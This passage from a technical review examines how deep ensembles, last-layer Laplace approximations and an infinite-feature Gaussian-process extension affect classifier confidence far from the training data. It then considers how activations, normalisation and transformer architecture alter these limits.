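To draw a sample, Wilson and colleagues start the last-layer weights at a random point near the trained ones, then run gradient descent until the outputs on the training data match those of the trained network. The descent removes the random offset in any direction that the training features cover and leaves it in the others. Run to convergence, this gives a Gaussian that is not full-rank, so the guarantee that some draws will disagree along a ray does not apply. For example, if every training feature vector in a two-feature network were a multiple of (1, 1), all the draws would have the same slope on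 a ray with u = (1, 1), and the averaged confidence there would tend to 1 unless that slope were zero. Wilson and colleagues stop the descent early on large datasets, which leaves some spread in the directions that the training features barely cover.

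## Combining ensembles with Gaussian layers, and reaching uniform confidence

The members of a deep ensemble can all predict the same class, and a Gaussian over one network's last layer doesn't account for networks with different hidden layers. In 2021, Eschenhagen and colleagues combined the two methods by fitting a Gaussian to the last layer of every ensemble member. This lowers the limiting confidence where the members agree on the class, but generally not to the uniform value 1/C. The same year, Kristiadi and colleagues reached 1/C by adding a random function whose variance grows faster than the square of the distance from the training data.

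### A Gaussian on every member

The combined method is a mixture of Laplace approximations. Its posterior is the weighted sum of the ensemble members' last-layer Gaussians, with weight πₘ for member m.

At a given input, let μₘᵢ and σₘᵢ² be the mean and variance of member m's logit for class i. The method shrinks each mean logit by the probit factor, applies the softmax and averages the resulting probabilities:

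pᵢ ≈ Σₘ πₘ · softmaxᵢ(zₘ), with zₘᵢ = μₘᵢ / √(1 + πσₘᵢ²/8),

where the π without a subscript is the number 3.14159.

To draw a network from the mixture, we pick member m with probability πₘ and then draw last-layer weights from its Gaussian. If a fraction vₘᵢ of the networks drawn from member m predict class i far from the training data, the exact limit of the averaged probability for that class is Σₘ πₘvₘᵢ.

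Suppose there are two classes, and each Gaussian alone settles at 0.69 for the class that its trained network prefers. If all five members prefer A, the mixture settles at 0.69, where the plain ensemble would settle at 1. If four prefer A and one prefers B, the limit is

0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.61,

compared with 0.80 for the plain ensemble. The table gives the limit for other splits and for narrower Gaussians.

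| Members preferring A and B | Plain ensemble | Each Gaussian at 0.69 | Each at 0.84 | Each at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The Gaussians make the most difference where the ensemble members agree. If the Gaussians are very narrow, the mixture behaves almost like the plain ensemble, and its confidence can still be close to 1.

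### The bound for several classes

Eschenhagen and colleagues prove a bound for any number of classes. They assume a ReLU network without biases, a non-zero input and the probit formula above. For one Gaussian, let wᵢ be the trained last-layer weights of class i, let λᵢ be the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance, and define

Bᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ / √(πλᵢ/8).

Each shrunken logit zᵢ grows in size along the ray but never exceeds Bᵢ in absolute value. The predicted class k can therefore lead class i by at most Bᵢ + Bₖ, which gives their Lemma 1:

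confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + Σᵢ≠ₖ exp(−(Bᵢ + Bₖ))).

With ten classes, the bound is 0.45 if every Bᵢ is 1 and 0.9996 if every Bᵢ is 5. The bound approaches 1/C as the Gaussians widen and 1 as they narrow. Theorem 2 applies the lemma to each ensemble member and takes the weighted average of the bounds.

The theorem's bound adds up each member's highest possible confidence, even if the members favour different classes. With equal weights, this gives the average of the members' bounds, which is also the expected bound for one member picked at random. The bound is therefore no tighter on average than a single Gaussian's, although Eschenhagen and colleagues suggest that it can be tighter because the members' bounds are unlikely all to be worse than that of a randomly picked member. The mixture's advantage over a single Gaussian comes from the disagreement between members that the bound ignores.

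With several classes, the probit formula can also change the predicted class, because it shrinks each logit according to that logit's variance. Suppose two independent logits have means 2α and α and variances 4α² and 0.25α². As α grows, the exact average probability of the first class tends to 0.69, but the formula's probability for the second class tends to 0.83.

The main conclusion, that the mixture's limiting confidence is below 1 wherever the features keep growing, does not depend on this formula or on the absence of biases. It holds because, as with two classes, a full-rank Gaussian produces some draws that predict each class.

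### Tests of the mixture

The 2021 experiments used image benchmarks and did not scale inputs along rays. The table below shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the mixture each had five members. The last column is the probability that a picture of a house number gets lower confidence than a CIFAR-10 test image.

| Method | Mean confidence, CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence, house numbers | Probability of correct ranking |
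|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 97.2% | 77.5% | 0.917 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 62.8% | 0.954 |
| One network, Gaussian last layer | 94.1% | 60.5% | 0.936 |
| Mixture | 93.8% | 52.3% | 0.962 |

The plain ensemble ranked the images better than the single Gaussian did, although it was slightly more confident on the house numbers. Lower confidence on unfamiliar images is useful only if confidence on familiar ones falls less.

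Eschenhagen and colleagues used the same prior variance for all members, choosing the largest that kept mean confidence on 2,000 validation images above a threshold. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 94%, just below the network's accuracy, which is why both Gaussian methods have a mean confidence near 94% on the test images.

On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a single network with a Gaussian last layer was better calibrated than a plain ensemble of ten and gave the true labels a higher log probability. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the ensemble was better calibrated than the mixture when the corruption was mild, but worse when it was severe. Eschenhagen and colleagues suggest that the ensemble was already well calibrated on mild corruption, so lowering its confidence further made it underconfident.

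The mixture needs little more computation than an ensemble. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 4.04 seconds with the mixture and 3.80 seconds with the ensemble. The mixture also required a single fit of about 156 seconds beforehand.

In a larger study, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that the Gaussians become less useful as the ensemble grows. They trained 30 copies of each network for tasks with photographs, text and molecules, and built ensembles of up to 20 with and without Gaussians. They then ranked five methods by the log probability each gave to test data, with 1 as the best rank. Adding a last-layer Laplace approximation improved the average rank of single networks from 4.6 to 3.1, but worsened that of ensembles of 20 from 2.2 to 3.4. Ensembles with Gaussians did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but often made worse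 predictions on familiar data.

Separately trained networks also seem to provide information about uncertainty that a Gaussian around one network does not. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement between two models that control a robot. Disagreement between two separately trained models tracked the robot's success rate much better than disagreement between a trained model and one sampled from its last-layer Gaussian. Fitting the Gaussian also took longer than training the second model.

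### Why confidence stays above 1/C

A plain ensemble's confidence reaches 1/C only if its members happen to split their votes equally among the classes. The obstacle with a fixed Gaussian is that the margin's variance grows only like α², so its standard deviation stays proportional to its mean.

Mixing several Gaussians does not change this growth rate. The variance of the mixture's margin is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, and both parts grow like α². *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) builds its confidence intervals from the same two parts.

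To reach 1/C without lowering confidence near the training data, the added variance must be small there and grow faster than α² farther out.

### Infinitely many features

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the α² growth to the finite number of ReLU features. For example, a model with a single input x might have features max(0, x − c), with kinks at c = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with an independent random weight of mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the weighted sum is the sum of (x − c)² over all kinks below x. If the kinks stop at 10, increasing x from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the variance by about 111. If they continue forever, the same increase multiplies it by about 1,014, because new features keep becoming active.

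The paper packs the kinks ever more densely and reduces the variance of each weight in proportion. In the limit, the sum is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. With kinks from zero upwards, its variance at x is

σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3,

where σ² sets its overall size. A mirrored set of features covers negative x. For an input with several coordinates, the paper averages the variances for the separate coordinates. It avoids multiplying them because the product would be zero whenever any coordinate was zero.

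The method adds an independent random function of this kind to each logit of a trained network with a Gaussian posterior. The functions have mean zero, so the mean logits don't change. Their variance is zero at the origin and small nearby. Centring and scaling the data to lie close to the origin therefore keeps the original posterior approximately valid, so the network needs no retraining.

The paper's Lemma 1 underestimates the variance near the origin. It gives an order of δ³ for inputs whose squared length is at most δ, but the proof mistakenly treats δ as a limit on the coordinates instead of their squares. The correct order is δ^1.5, which for δ = 0.01 is 0.001 instead of 0.000001. Scaling the inputs down or choosing a smaller σ² can still make the variance negligible.

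At αx, the added variance is α³ times its value at x. The mean logits grow at most linearly in α, so dividing them by a standard deviation that grows like α^1.5 makes them shrink at least as fast as 1/√α. As α grows, the differences between the logits therefore vanish, and the softmax probability of each class approaches 1/C. This result, the paper's Theorem 4, holds for any number of classes and every non-zero input, assuming the probit formula and a linear approximation of the network in its weights.

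For two classes, suppose the mean of the margin is α and its variance is α³. At α = 100, the probit formula gives

100 / √(1 + π · 1,000,000/8) ≈ 0.16,

and the logistic function of 0.16 is 0.54. The table compares this with a variance of α².

| α | Plain network | Variance α² | Variance α³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.623 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.540 |
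| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.504 |
| limit | 1 | 0.831 | 0.5 |

The approach to 0.5 is slow. Far out, halving the remaining excess takes four times the distance.

Counting how often each class has the largest logit across draws gives the same limit without either approximation. If we divide every logit at αx by α^1.5, the network's own contribution vanishes as α grows, because it grows only like α in any draw. This leaves an independent normal variable for each class, with mean zero and the same variance, so every class is equally likely to have the largest logit. The gaps between the undivided logits grow like α^1.5, so at large α almost every draw gives one class a probability near 1. These draws are split evenly between the classes, so their average is uniform.

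### Tests of the infinite-feature extension

Kristiadi and colleagues first tested the limit by multiplying ordinary test images by a growing factor α. The confidence of a last-layer Laplace approximation stayed above the uniform level, most clearly on handwritten digits. With the extension, confidence fell to that level at fairly small α.

Another test used 2,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied by 2,000. Adding the extension to a Laplace approximation over all layers lowered mean confidence from 64.5% to 29.9% with CIFAR-10 networks and from 63.4% to 27.5% with networks trained on house numbers. The ideal was 10%, but each prediction averaged only ten draws. If each draw gave full confidence to one of the ten classes at random, mean confidence after averaging would still be 27.5%, so the small number of draws probably explains most of the gap.

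For inputs of ordinary size, the added variance is too small to have much effect. The paper therefore applies the same construction to the outputs of each hidden layer, after centring and scaling them with the training data. An image that is close to the training images pixel by pixel can still have unusual hidden-layer outputs, which raise the variance. Each layer has its own σ², chosen to give validation labels a high probability and, optionally, to make predictions on smoothed noise images more uniform.

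The table gives the false-positive rate, the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Each figure is an average over five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training data | One network | Deep ensemble | Gaussian last layer | Extension, tuned on labels | Extension, tuned on labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28.2 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
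| CIFAR-10 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| House numbers | 17.8 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 63.0 |

The plain ensemble beat the single network on digits and house numbers but did worse on CIFAR-10, at 51.0% against 38.9%. The appendix traces most of this gap to uniform noise, where the ensemble's rate was 86.0% and the single network's 26.2%. Averaged over the other four sets, the two were almost equal, at 47.4% and 47.2%. (The appendix's five figures have slightly higher averages than the main table, but the gap of 12 points is the same.)

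The ensemble's mean confidence on the noise was 73.9%, compared with 64.7% for the single network. Averaging cannot have caused this difference, because an averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average. The members must therefore have been more confident on the noise, on average, than the single network. Different random starts might have given quite a different result.

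On digits, the ensemble had a mean confidence of 99.9% on uniform noise and accepted every noise image. The extension tuned only on labels had a mean confidence of 15.1% and accepted none. On pictures of letters, which look more like digits than noise does, the extension's false-positive rate was 21.9%, no better than the ensemble's 21.4%.

Tuning on noise improved detection but harmed calibration. On CIFAR-10 test images, the calibration error was 2.8 percentage points for the Gaussian last layer, 3.6 for the extension tuned on labels, and 12.5 for the extension tuned on both labels and noise. The plain ensemble also had an error of 2.8, and its accuracy was a point higher, at 95.3%.

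Researchers have also redesigned single networks to become less confident far from the data. Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs, and the logit for this class grows with the squares of the features. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) uses a second network to shift the prediction towards the uniform value 1/C.

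## At what distance the limit is reached, and which networks it does not cover

The vote-share limit holds as α goes to infinity, but every real input is finite. The distance at which the limit becomes a good approximation depends on where each member enters its outer region and how large its slope gap is. Some inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, have a bounded range and may reach the end of it before that distance. In some architectures, the members' predictions never become one-hot.

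### The saturation distance of one member

For a single ReLU network in its outer region, the convergence bound guarantees a confidence of 1 − ε once α is at least [ln((C − 1)/ε) − b]/m. With ten classes, a slope gap m of 0.5, an intercept gap b of −3 and a target confidence of 0.99, this is

(ln 900 + 3)/0.5 = (6.80 + 3)/0.5 ≈ 19.6.

The slope gap has the largest effect, and dividing it by ten increases the distance to 196. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all nine rival classes are equally close. If only one rival has these gaps and the others are far behind, the confidence reaches 0.99 at a distance of about 15.2.

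These figures apply only if the member is already in its outer region. If it enters that region at α = 50, its confidence at α = 20 depends on the slopes of a different region, where a different class may have the largest logit.

Whether a point on the ray is in the outer region depends on each hidden unit's input t and the rate t′ at which t changes along the ray. An input is moving towards zero if t and t′ have opposite signs. If no input is moving towards zero, no unit switches on or off further out, so the point is in the outer region. Otherwise, the next switch comes after a further distance equal to the smallest −t/t′ among the units whose inputs are moving towards zero. Repeating the calculation just past each switch leads to the last kink, where the outer region begins.

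### The slowest member

Let εₘ(α) be the probability that member m still gives to classes other than the one it votes for. Its probability for any class is then within εₘ of 1 or 0, so the averaged probability of class i satisfies

|pᵢ(α) − vᵢ| ≤ Σₘ πₘεₘ(α).

Suppose five equally weighted members have the gaps above, except for one with a slope gap of 0.05. At α = 20, four members are within 0.01 of a one-hot prediction, but the fifth may still spread its probability across classes or favour a class other than its final one. The average can therefore differ from the vote share by up to 0.21. The bound guarantees a difference of at most 0.01 only from α = 164, when the fifth member is within 0.05 of its limit. A larger ensemble is more likely to contain a member with a very small slope gap, but each member has less weight.

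A Gaussian posterior has no slowest member, because some draws have slopes arbitrarily close to zero. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that the confidence stays high on true data, at α = 1, and converges at some finite α. Strictly, the confidence only gets close to its limit. For a margin whose slope has mean 1 and variance 4, with no intercept, the remaining gap is about 0.072/α² for large α, whereas a single member's error shrinks exponentially. The gap falls below 0.01 near α = 2.7 but reaches 0.0001 only near α = 27.

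### Pixels between 0 and 1

An image with at least one fully bright pixel leaves the set of valid images as soon as α exceeds 1. Other rays can stay within the set for longer, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so no straight line between two valid images is longer than √3072, or about 55. A ray may reach its outer region within that length, but it is not guaranteed to. If it doesn't, the theorem does not apply to any valid image on the ray, and the vote shares do not predict an ensemble's confidence there.

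Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale images of uniform noise before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. They also tested networks trained to give low confidence on noise. This training finds the point of highest confidence near each noise image and lowers the confidence there. The table gives the median scaling factor, α, over 10,000 trials.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Training against noise |
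|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 |

These are the smallest values of α that gave the required confidence, so the predictions may not have settled there. For digits, the special training moved the high confidence out to a distance no input will ever reach, although the theorem still applies to the network.

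Hein and colleagues also clipped scaled noise back to the range from 0 to 1. Networks with ordinary training assigned a confidence above 95% to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images. This is evidence of overconfidence on valid images, but not of the limit along a ray, because clipping moves the images off the ray. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1, and at larger α the image becomes plain white.

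Networks can also be overconfident on inputs that have not been scaled. On smoothed noise with valid pixel values, the mean confidence of ordinary networks ranged from 46% for digits to 82.5% for CIFAR-10. When Hein and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to maximize the confidence, it reached 100% on all four datasets. The outer regions cannot explain failures like these, so averaging will not necessarily fix them in the way one would expect from vote shares.

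### Scaling only the date

A date has no upper limit, so it fits the theorem better. In Hoffmann and Klein's model of Alzheimer's disease, the prediction date grows while the brain scan stays fixed. By their corollary, some class's probability still tends to 1 for almost every input, provided that the rows of V differ in the date column.

The model has two networks. The first takes a patient's earlier visits, each with a scan, a date and a disease score, and produces a weight matrix for each visit. The mean of these matrices becomes the last layer of the second network, which classifies a new scan at a new date. For a fixed history, the second network is an ordinary ReLU classifier, so its prediction becomes certain as the date gets later. Because the last layer differs between patients, the class eventually predicted can differ too, whereas an ordinary classifier eventually predicts the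 same class for every patient.

In the Bayesian version, Hoffmann and Klein fit a Laplace approximation to each patient's last layer, sample the logits and average the probabilities. This takes one or two seconds per patient. They chose the prior variance partly with data from outside the training period, which probably helped the method in the tests below.

They first tested both versions on simulated patients with brain lesions and ten levels of disease. The training period ran from April 2019 to June 2020, and the test dates outside it ranged from 2015 to 2024. The results below are for 1,000 patients, averaged over ten runs.

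| Test dates | Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training period | Plain | 78.1% | not compared here |
| Inside the training period | Bayesian | 78.1% | not compared here |
| Outside it | Plain | 14.0% | 0.64 |
| Outside it | Bayesian | 13.9% | 0.39 |

The Bayesian version made predictions less confident but no more accurate, and an accuracy of 14% is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

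Hoffmann and Klein conclude that the limiting behaviour already appears a few years beyond the data. One of their plots supports this, with nearly all the probability on a single level of disease. But many of the plain model's predictions outside the training period were still well short of certainty, since its mean confidence there was at most about 0.78. This bound holds because calibration error is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The Bayesian version's mean confidence was at most 0.53, which still leaves room for considerable overconfidence.

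The test on real data used models trained on 942 scans of 242 people, all from 2005 to 2008. The classes were normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the calibration error on later scans of people from the original study period.

| Model | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, without the patient's history | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| The same with a Gaussian last layer | 0.38 | 0.34 |
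| Network with the patient's history | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| The same with a Gaussian last layer | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Using the patient's history helped more than the Gaussian did. The samples are small, with 92 scans in the earlier period and 11 in the later one, so the differences in the last column are weak evidence.

The log loss again suggests that the predictions were still well short of the limit. For the network without history, it was 1.51 in the earlier period and 1.67 in the later one, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 22% and 19% for the true class. The loss would have been much higher if the network had been almost certain and often wrong. The data show that the network was harmfully overconfident after a decade, but not that its predictions had become one-hot for everyone.

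### Bounded activations

A tanh unit outputs values between −1 and 1, and a sigmoid unit between 0 and 1. With finitely many such units in the last hidden layer, the logits are bounded. Along a ray, every first-layer unit levels off, so the later layers and the logits do too. Each member's predicted probabilities therefore converge to fixed values below 1.

The averaged prediction converges to the mean of the members' limiting probabilities, which generally differs from the share of members that favour a class. If three members settle at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for class A, the average settles at 0.6, although two thirds of the members favour A.

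The difference may be too small to matter. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If a classifier's margin levelled off at 20, its confidence would be within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1, so the vote share would still be a very close approximation for members like this.

### GELU and SiLU

The GELU and the SiLU, also called Swish, are smooth relatives of the ReLU. The GELU multiplies its input t by Φ(t), and the SiLU multiplies it by logistic(t). Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to the GELU. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for a single unit with either function, the output at λt divided by λ tends to max(0, t) as λ grows.

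This extends to whole networks. A GELU differs from a ReLU by at most 0.17, and a SiLU by at most 0.28. Replacing every GELU with a ReLU therefore changes each first-layer output by at most 0.17. Each later layer multiplies the accumulated change by fixed weights and adds at most 0.17 per unit, so the logits of the two networks differ by at most a constant, however large the input.

If the ReLU version has a single largest slope along a ray, its margins grow without limit, and shifting them by a constant does not change that. The GELU network therefore becomes certain of the same class and casts the same vote, so the vote-share result holds. The two limits can differ only on rays where the largest slope is tied.

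Using GELU instead of ReLU usually adds little to the saturation distance. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 64 GELU units, and two classes' output weights differ by 0.1 for every unit. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17, so the margin changes by at most 64 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.09. With a slope gap of 0.5, this adds at most 2.2 to the saturation distance. In a deep network, the bound on the change in margin can be much larger.

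Measurements by Rocha and colleagues agree with this. For a GELU network of 64 units trained on x², they added up the slopes that the units contribute far from the data. The totals were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, matching the slopes they measured at x = 200 and x = −200.

### Gated units

Many language models use a gated unit called SwiGLU, which passes one linear function of the input through a SiLU and multiplies the result by a second linear function. *PowLU* (2026) notes that SwiGLU's output approaches x² for large inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces extremely large activations in the language model Llama 2 7B to blocks of these units, and calls such a block a "directional quadratic amplifier".

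In a classifier with one gated layer and no normalisation, the logits along αv grow like α²qᵢ, where qᵢ is a fixed coefficient for each class. If a single class has the largest coefficient, the member's prediction approaches one-hot as α grows, and gets close to it at a smaller α than in a ReLU network with comparable gaps. With a gap of 0.5 in the coefficients, −3 in the constants and no linear term, the bound guarantees a confidence of 0.99 from α = 4.4, compared with α = 19.6 for the ReLU network.

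Each additional gated layer can square the growth, so the logits can grow as α⁴ after two layers and α⁸ after three. Dividing the logits by this power leaves a finite limit, so the proof still works when one class has the largest leading coefficient. The members' votes then depend on these coefficients, and the vote-share result still holds. If all the leading coefficients tie, smaller terms decide the outcome and the proof needs more detail.

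However, the infinite-feature extension no longer drives the confidence to 1/C when the logits grow like α², because the standard deviation of its added random function grows only like α¹·⁵.

### Normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales units with averages taken over a batch of training examples. At test time these averages are fixed, so the operation is affine and the ReLU theorem applies unchanged.

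Layer normalisation instead computes a mean and variance across the units for each input:

LN(z) = γ(z − mean)/√(variance + ε) + β.

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, multiplying z by a positive number does not change the layer's output. If the layer acts directly on the input, it cancels α, and the prediction at 1,000x is the same as at x. The members' predictions do not become one-hot as α grows, and their average stays at its value for x. Members that are 99.99% confident at x remain so all along the ray.

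Invariance to input scale is useful when scale carries no information, as with the overall brightness of a photograph, but harmful when an extreme value should trigger an alarm, because no score computed from the prediction can distinguish a measurement vector from the same vector multiplied by a thousand.

A normalisation layer later in the network also prevents unlimited growth if nothing bypasses it. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that the length of a layer-normalised vector with d entries is at most

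max|γ| · √d + ‖β‖.

A continuous final layer that receives this vector therefore has bounded outputs for all inputs. They prove the same for RMS normalisation, a common variant that does not subtract the mean. Their theorem is about regression, but it also applies to each logit of a classifier.

Such a bound can still allow extreme confidence. With d = 256, γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalised vector has length at most 16. If the last-layer weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1 and their biases are equal, the margin can reach 16, which gives a confidence within about 10⁻⁷ of 1.

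Ziomek and colleagues study infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. They prove that without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Adding one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set that meets their conditions. The expected output is an average over random initialisations, which is equivalent to averaging the raw outputs of an infinite ensemble. In this idealised setting, averaging the logits of networks with layer normalisation would therefore not produce unlimited margins. The result does not cover training with the usual classification loss.

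Ziomek and colleagues tested ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. Without normalisation, the predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data, but they quickly levelled off when the network had one normalisation layer. On proteins larger than those in the training data, adding this layer raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50. Ziomek and colleagues note, however, that for some datasets the predictions should continue a linear trend.

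They also prove that a network with layer normalisation can fit its training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs, because a connection can bypass the normalisation.

### Transformers with continuous inputs

Transformers have many such bypasses. In the common "pre-norm" design, each attention or feed-forward block receives a normalised copy of the current activations and adds its output to the unnormalised activations. Naim and colleagues point out that normalising inside the blocks does not bound the sum, because an unbounded input can bypass them.

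Suppose the token (the unit of input) from which the model makes its prediction has an embedding that grows like αe. Each attention and feed-forward block normalises its input, so its output is bounded. Without a final normalisation, the logits are therefore αUe plus a bounded remainder, where U is the output matrix. If Ue has a single largest entry, the member's prediction becomes one-hot as α grows, and the vote-share result holds. The attention and feed-forward blocks do not affect the vote in this limit.

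If the model applies a final normalisation, the growing term determines the direction of the normalised vector. The prediction then converges to a constant that depends on e but not on the other tokens, provided that subtracting the mean does not reduce e to zero. The members' predictions need not become one-hot, and their average tends to the mean of their limiting probabilities. If the model instead reads its prediction from a separate token that does not contain the scaled input, the logits stay bounded with or without the final normalisation.

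Experiments by Naim and colleagues fit this derivation. They trained 12-layer transformers to predict a polynomial's value at a new point from examples supplied with the question. Predictions levelled off at one value for large positive inputs and another for large negative ones, whatever the function or the examples. Retraining without the final normalisation removed the bound but did not improve extrapolation. When the polynomials' coefficients ranged up to ten times their training values, the model without normalisation had a mean squared error of 36.0, compared with 27.1 for the standard model.

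Attention can also preserve the input's scale instead of cancelling it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) proves that, in layers containing only attention, multiplying the input by c also multiplies the output by c if the attention weights do not change. The predicted class then stays the same, but the margins grow with c, so the softmax becomes one-hot and the vote-share result holds again.

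The paper found that, in full transformers, training for scale invariance made the attention outputs larger than the activations that bypass them. This reduces the bypass's influence at the scales used in training. In a pre-norm model, the bypass would still dominate at large enough scales, because the attention outputs are bounded and the bypass activations are not.

Normalised networks with many inputs may also behave better than these limits require. Rocha and colleagues discuss earlier experiments on eight datasets in which convolutional networks and transformers tended towards a constant prediction as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier trained on log loss is the frequency of each class. An ensemble of such classifiers would also tend towards the class frequencies. No theorem guarantees this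 pattern along every ray.

Text inputs cannot be scaled along a ray, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and multiplying a word by 1,000 has no meaning. Ulmer and Cinà likewise exclude categorical features from their argument, since these have no limit at infinity. One could scale the vectors that represent words inside the model, but no text can produce the scaled vectors.
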